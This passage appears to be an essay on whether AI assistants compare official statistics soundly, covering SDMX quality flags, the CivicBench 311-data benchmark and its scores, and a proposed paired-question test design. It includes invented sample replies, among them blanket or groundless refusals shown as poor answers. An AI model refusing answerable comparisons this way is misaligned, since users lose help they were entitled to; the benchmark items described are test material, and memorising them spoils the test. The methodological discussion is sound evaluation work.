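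The Market Research Society, a British trade body, found similar inconsistency when it asked chatbots for the UK's quarterly growth in 1973 (*Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data*, 2025). Microsoft's Copilot got all four quarters wrong, then got all four right when given the same prompt again. Perplexity gave different figures every time, while Gemini's matched the official ones. Current assistants may well do better than those in either test.

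In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) describe the IMF's remedy, a system of the same name in which a language model turns the user's request into a query that runs on a statistical agency's own database. The model doesn't have to recall or guess the number because it comes from the database. They report that this returns the exact published figure "every time".

### An exact figure from the wrong series

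Somebody still has to choose which figure to request. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists 20 sources and 11 indicators that might be relevant when a user asks for "economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7. It also gives an example in which a chatbot put a country's debt at 117.1 per cent of its annual output. That answer was plausible but matched neither of the IMF's published figures, which were 123.256 per cent for gross debt and 97.594 per cent for net debt, which subtracts certain financial assets.

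Suppose a second country has gross debt of 110 per cent and net debt of 100 per cent. The first country has more gross debt but slightly less net debt. If an assistant retrieved net debt for the first country and gross debt for the second, it would report two exact figures, 98 and 110 per cent, that make a small difference look large.

Better descriptions of the data make such mistakes less likely. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that gaps in metadata, the information that describes a dataset, can lead a system to treat "inflation" as whichever indicator is easiest to find. Official sources can also give different figures for indicators with the same name. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Nigeria and other African countries, takes each indicator from a single source because the World Bank's database and national health surveys give different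 fertility rates.

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured how much metadata helps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat's data, three times each. The questions named the dataset, but the model had to choose the right categories and units. It got 27.8 per cent of the answers exactly right unaided and 51.1 per cent when given a card describing the dataset's codes. With the card, 4 of the 90 answers failed because of a wrong category, down from 39.

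Allowing up to three attempts raised the share of exact answers to 76.7 per cent. Simply sending the request again worked as well as telling the model what had gone wrong. About one in five programs that ran without an error message still gave a wrong answer. Some reported the wrong unit, for example by confusing percentage points with per cent. A rise in unemployment from 5 to 6 per cent is an increase of one percentage point, or 20 per cent.

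StatGPT's method can guarantee that a number is the one the agency published, but not that two agencies counted the same thing. For example, a perfect query could return the published numbers of recorded rapes in Sweden and Germany, but Brå found that counting by German rules would cut the Swedish figure by three quarters.

### Warnings attached to single figures

Statistical agencies already mark some comparability problems with flags, which are short, machine-readable codes attached to individual figures in a table. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) lists the flags used in an international standard for exchanging statistical data, and several of them concern comparability.

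| Flag | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| B | Time series break | The content or method has changed since the previous period |
| D | Definition differs | The figure departs slightly from the established method |
| U | Low reliability | The figure exists, but its quality is low |
| W | Includes data from another category | The figure covers more than its label suggests |
| K | Data included in another category | The data are missing here because another category contains them |
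| R | Excludes one or more subcategories | The figure covers less than its label suggests |

Eurostat uses lower-case versions of the first three, and its "d" directs the reader to the metadata for an explanation. SDMX also has a separate code list for the reasons behind a break. An assistant that retrieves a flagged figure can therefore often find out what changed, if the program that fetches the number also fetches the flag.

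Whether a flag matters depends on the question, so an assistant that objected to every flagged figure would raise false alarms. In an invented example, country X's unemployment rate rises from 6.0 per cent in 2023 to 7.5 per cent in 2024, and the second figure is flagged "b" for a break in the series. Country Y's rate rises from 6.5 to 6.8 per cent under an unchanged method. If a user asks where unemployment rose more, the assistant should warn that some or all of X's increase may come from the new method. If the user asks which country had the higher rate in 2024, the break doesn't matter so long as X's new method matches Y's.

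A figure without a flag may not have been checked. In databases where flags are optional, SDMX's rules allow software to treat such a figure as "normal". The November 2025 version added codes for figures whose status is unknown or unavailable from an outside organisation, which should help where agencies use them.

Flags mark departures from a dataset's rules, but those rules may allow countries to count differently. If a crime dataset's rules require each country to report offences as its own law defines them, a country that follows the rules has no departure to flag, even though its figure may not be comparable with its neighbour's. The warning may appear only in a general note about the dataset, so an assistant needs to read that note as well as the flags.

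Adding figures together loses more information. In *Aggregating flags*, Mészáros describes a method for giving one flag to a total for several countries. The agency ranks the flags in advance and gives the total the highest-ranked flag that any country has. If breaks rank first, a break in one small country's data will give the total a "b" and hide another country's "d" or "u".

The OECD points out that reference periods, revision footnotes and notes on method can disappear when an AI system passes on a figure. The European higher-education database ETER, in its *Quality Statement*, leaves users to decide whether flagged data are good enough for their purpose, but they can't do this if an AI system gives them only the number.

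### Four cities' service requests

*CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems respect the limits of their data when they do the analysis themselves. It combines about 2.5 million requests that people made to 311 services in Austin, Boston, Chicago and San Francisco in 2024 and 2025 with weather records, maps and census estimates. Americans use 311 to report problems such as blocked drains and broken street lights to their city. Each of the 400 tasks concerns one city, and the system can consult 16 files about that city.

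One task includes an oversight note with the claim that water and sewer requests changed unevenly across San Francisco. The system has to find the three districts with the highest change between 2024 and 2025, and keep that measurement separate from any claim about its cause. In other tasks, the system has to determine which areas exceeded a threshold or whether the records are suitable for a particular use.

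Each task calls for a direct answer, a qualified answer or a refusal. When refusing in CivicBench, the system identifies a category or level of detail that the records lack, then offers the most detailed alternative they support. For example, if a user asks for the hour when most complaints arrived but the files record only dates, the system should say that the times are missing and give the busiest days.

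Qualified answers are common in CivicBench partly because complaint counts measure how often residents report problems, which may not match how many problems there are. Suppose one district has 400 potholes and its residents report 30 per cent of them, while another has 600 and its residents report 15 per cent. The city will receive 120 reports from the first district and 90 from the second. An assistant can say that the first district reported more potholes, but it would be wrong to conclude that its roads were worse, because the second district has more potholes.

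Request counts can mislead when they are used to compare conditions in different cities. CivicBench's files contain 1,454,388 requests from San Francisco and 445,933 from Chicago, which has more than three times as many people. San Francisco therefore has about ten times as many requests per resident, but its streets and drains are unlikely to be ten times worse. The cities may differ in which services they offer through 311, how easy it is to report a problem, or how many entries they create for one problem. CivicBench asks about only one city at a time, so it doesn't test whether a system would notice that such a comparison can mislead.

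Some tasks compare richer and poorer areas within a city. A higher number of requests from poorer areas doesn't necessarily mean that poorer people make more requests, because the requests may come from better-off residents or from people who work there and live elsewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore treat an area's poverty rate as a description of the area and expect systems to qualify any conclusion based on it.

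### Scores for the calculation and the limit

A program scores each reply from 0 to 1 by checking the numbers, the order of any ranking, the sources and period covered, and the kind of claim made. A qualified answer gets credit for its caveat only if the system has done the supporting calculation. A refusal has to identify a real gap in the records and supply the best alternative. Unfinished and badly formatted replies score zero.

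These rules are meant to stop a system from earning marks through vague caution. They mostly work, since a program that always refused scored only 0.098 on average. But perfect marks on all 24 refusal tasks would give an average of only 0.06, so the scoring still gives a little credit for refusing questions that have answers.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models in two settings. In the ordinary setting, a model kept the full record of its searches and calculations. In the summary setting, it kept only the last two steps and a structured summary of its findings, with the source, area and period for each. GPT-5.6-terra scored highest, averaging 0.541 in the ordinary setting and 0.558 in the summary setting. It got no task exactly right, so its score came entirely from partly correct answers. Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate of exact answers, 1.5 per cent (six tasks), in the summary setting.

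The low scores partly reflect difficulties unrelated to recognising the limits of data. In the ordinary setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite finished only 38 per cent of the tasks and averaged 0.097 across all tasks, or about 0.26 per finished task. Four of the nine models scored below 0.17 in that setting, which was the average for a stock reply based on the task description without any use of the data.

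For two models, Wu and colleagues also report scores by type of answer. The table gives their results with the summary.

| Answer called for | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 122 | 0.298 | 0.350 |
| Qualified | 254 | 0.393 | 0.319 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 24 | 0.084 | 0.018 |

Both models did worst when they should have refused. They may have missed the gap in the records, or found it but given the wrong alternative. The average score doesn't distinguish these cases, although the second kind of reply would help a user far more.

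In the ordinary setting, DeepSeek's finished answers had calculation errors on 277 tasks and errors about limits or alternatives on 195, with some tasks in both groups. The summary reduced calculation errors to 262, but errors about limits or alternatives rose to 197. DeepSeek's average score for qualified answers still rose from 0.281 to 0.393. Better calculation probably explains much of that gain, because a caveat earns no credit unless the calculation is correct.

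The most serious weakness is that the wording of the questions reveals which type of answer is expected. Wu and colleagues generated the questions from templates, with wording that differs between types, and they report that the question alone is enough to predict the type with perfect accuracy. In the San Francisco task, for example, the instruction to separate measurement from cause makes it nearly obvious that the answer should be qualified. A high score would therefore not show that a model can recognise the limits of data when a user asks an ordinary question.

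### When a test measures something else

Construct validity applies to AI benchmarks as well as to tests of people. Here the construct is the ability to tell whether the available figures support the comparison a user wants. A benchmark score is good evidence of that ability only if models succeed by using it and fail because they lack it.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. These percentages are somewhat rough because agreement between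 reviewers who coded the same papers was only 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues' first recommendation is to define the ability being tested precisely and measure its parts separately. CivicBench combines at least three: finding the right records, calculating correctly and recognising what the result doesn't support. A model weak at arithmetic can score badly even if it understands every limitation. Bean and colleagues make a similar point about GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems that also tests reading comprehension.

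They also recommend checking whether formatting rules affect the results. The instructions in Necula's first version of the Eurostat test didn't specify how a program should label the entries in a ranking or write its units. The marking program required the label "code" and rejected answers that used "geo". When she specified the format, the score with metadata and error messages rose by 23.4 percentage points, which suggests that nearly a quarter of the answers had failed because the instructions were incomplete.

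Shortcuts can make a model look better than it is. In *DSGym* (2026), researchers withheld the data files from three benchmarks meant to test data analysis. Performance fell by 86.8 per cent on one, but by only 44.4 and 40.5 per cent on the others. Models could answer many of the questions from memory or general knowledge. An assistant could likewise have memorised that Swedish and German rape figures aren't comparable without being able to spot the same fault in figures it had never seen.

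Marking rules can also penalise the behaviour that a test should reward. In *StatABench* (2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis, the grading instructions fail any reply that discusses methods or conditions without stating a conclusion. That rule is sensible when the data support a conclusion, but in a test of faulty comparisons it would fail many of the best replies. AbstentionBench has the opposite problem, because it accepts vague refusals that give the user no useful information.

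### Pairs of questions with the same wording

Every benchmark described so far that tests comparability has at least one of these faults, but together they suggest how researchers could design one that avoids them. Researchers could write each question once and attach it to two sets of source notes, only one of which would make the comparison sound.

In an invented pair, a user asks, "Which city took longer to repair its potholes last year, A or B?" City A publishes a median of 9 days and city B a median of 6. A's notes add that it typically assigned a crew after 4 days. In both versions, A stops the clock when a crew fills the hole. The versions differ in one sentence about B:

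- in the sound version, B also stops the clock when a crew fills the hole;
- in the faulty version, B stops the clock when it assigns a crew.

The right answer to the sound version is A. In the faulty version, B's 6-day median excludes the time between assigning a crew and filling the hole. If that step usually takes more than 3 days, B could be the slower city, so the published medians aren't enough to answer the question.

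Because the question is the same in both versions, its wording can't reveal the answer. If researchers removed the notes, the two versions would be identical. A system that objects with probability q regardless of the notes gets both versions right with probability

q(1 − q),

which is never more than 25 per cent. Always answering and always objecting both score zero. If a system gets both versions right in 70 per cent of 200 pairs, it must be using the notes.

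A system could also take a cruder shortcut and object whenever two sources describe their methods differently, without working out whether the difference matters. Researchers can test for this with a third version, in which B still stops the clock when it assigns crews but reports 12 days instead of 6. B's repairs can't have taken less time than assigning the crews, so B was slower than A despite the mismatch, and a system that objects to the comparison is mistaken.

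The notes should also resemble those an assistant would find in practice. Some pairs could use flags, and others could use a footnote in a separate file. Researchers would need to log which files the system opened. If a model answered without opening B's notes, it needs better instructions or search tools. If it had read them, it failed to apply them.

Invented cities prevent a model from relying on memory, and they let researchers change a single sentence. But real sources are longer and messier, so the test should include some too, preferably ones that nobody has discussed online. Keeping part of the collection secret would help, as Bean and colleagues recommend for benchmarks generally.

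### Scoring one pair

Some benchmarks already report false alarms separately from other errors. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), for example, tests AI agents on a simulated company's sales and support records and reports refusals of answerable questions separately from accuracy. The pothole test would have four scores.

Two of the scores are the detection and false-alarm rates, which are also used for the cancer questions. Diagnosis is the share of faulty comparisons for which the assistant correctly explains why the comparison is faulty. The last score rates how useful the assistant's substitute for the comparison is, from 0 to 2. A reply gets 0 if it gives the user nothing usable, 1 if it gives the published figures and explains what each covers, and 2 if it finds a comparison that the sources support.

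In the faulty version, such a comparison exists. A typically took 4 days to assign a crew and B took 6, so A was faster at that stage. The best reply would be something like this:

> These figures don't show which city took longer to repair its potholes. City A's median of 9 days is the time until a crew fills the hole, but City B's median of 6 days is only the time until the city assigns a crew. You can compare how long they took to assign a crew, which was typically 4 days in A and 6 in B.

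Four invented assistants show why the scores need to be separate.

| Assistant | Reply to the sound version | Reply to the faulty version | Detection | False alarm | Right reason | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A, by 9 days to 6." | "A, by 9 days to 6." | No | No | No | 0 |
| 2 | "Cities' figures can't be compared." | "Cities' figures can't be compared." | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
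| 3 | "A, by 9 days to 6." | "I can't say, because the data may be out of date." | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | "A, by 9 days to 6." | The full reply above | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

A test that counted only objections to faulty questions would rank assistants 2, 3 and 4 equally. Adding the false-alarm score shows that assistant 2 also objects to sound questions. Assistant 3 still scores as well as assistant 4 until the graders check the reason it gives for objecting.

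The substitute score also separates useful qualified answers from bare refusals. Suppose a fifth assistant gave the right reason in the faulty version and reported both medians with their definitions, but overlooked A's time to assign a crew. It would score 1 for its substitute. Its reply would be honest and reasonably helpful, but the user would have to find the common measure herself.

CivicBench gives no credit for a caveat when the supporting calculation is wrong. The pothole test could instead record calculation errors separately, so that developers know which skill to work on. If assistant 4 misread the 4 days as 5, it should lose marks for accuracy but keep those for detection and diagnosis.

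### Realistic proportions

Pairs contain equal numbers of sound and faulty comparisons, which makes detection and false alarms easier to measure but is unrealistic. In CivicBench, 278 of the 400 tasks call for a qualified answer or a refusal. Those proportions result from how Wu and colleagues built the tasks, not from a survey of what people ask about their city.

Suppose an assistant detects 80 per cent of faulty comparisons and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound ones. In a test that pairs each faulty comparison with a sound one, 89 per cent of its objections would be correct. If only 13 per cent of users' comparisons were faulty, that figure would fall to 54 per cent. Nearly half of the assistant's objections in ordinary use could therefore be wrong, even if it seemed dependable in the test.

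Nobody knows the true percentage for comparisons between groups. Researchers could estimate it by drawing a random sample of comparative questions from real conversations, with users' permission, and having experts check the figures behind them. They could then use the pairs to measure the assistant's two error rates and the sample to weight them. The sample would also show whether the pairs cover the faults people encounter. If most of those faults came from different age limits, a test consisting mainly of invented crime figures would be a poor guide.

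CivicBench also has only 24 refusal tasks, too few for a precise estimate. If a model gave the right kind of refusal in 12 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 per cent. With 200 faulty comparisons, the range around a result of 50 per cent would be roughly 43 to 57 per cent. Wu and colleagues group related tasks when they calculate their margins of error, because several versions of the same question shouldn't count as independent evidence.

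### Questions on which experts disagree

To decide which comparisons are faulty, three people who know the subject could work independently from the original notes for each item. They would judge whether the figures follow different rules and, separately, whether the difference could change the answer. Keeping these judgments separate would show what any disagreement is about. For example, all three might see that two police forces count repeated offences differently, but disagree about whether that could account for a twofold gap between their figures.

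An item should enter the main key only if the experts agree on both points, perhaps after pointing out any notes the others missed. They should also write down the reason for each fault before seeing any model's reply, because a fluent but mistaken explanation might persuade them.

If disagreement remains, the researchers should mark the item as disputed and keep it in the test. Dropping disputed items would leave only the easy cases, and choosing the majority's answer would penalise an assistant for agreeing with a respectable minority. The comparison between the two countries that score 0.46 and 0.44 for emancipative values could be such an item, given the dispute over invariance.

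Disputed items shouldn't count towards detection or false alarms, because they have no agreed answer. Graders could check whether the reply describes the disagreement correctly and explains how it affects the user's question. A reply that says only that experts disagree would get no credit. Researchers should also report how many items are disputed. If the experts disagreed on 60 of 300 comparisons, a perfect score on the other 240 would not measure how the assistant handles the disputed fifth.
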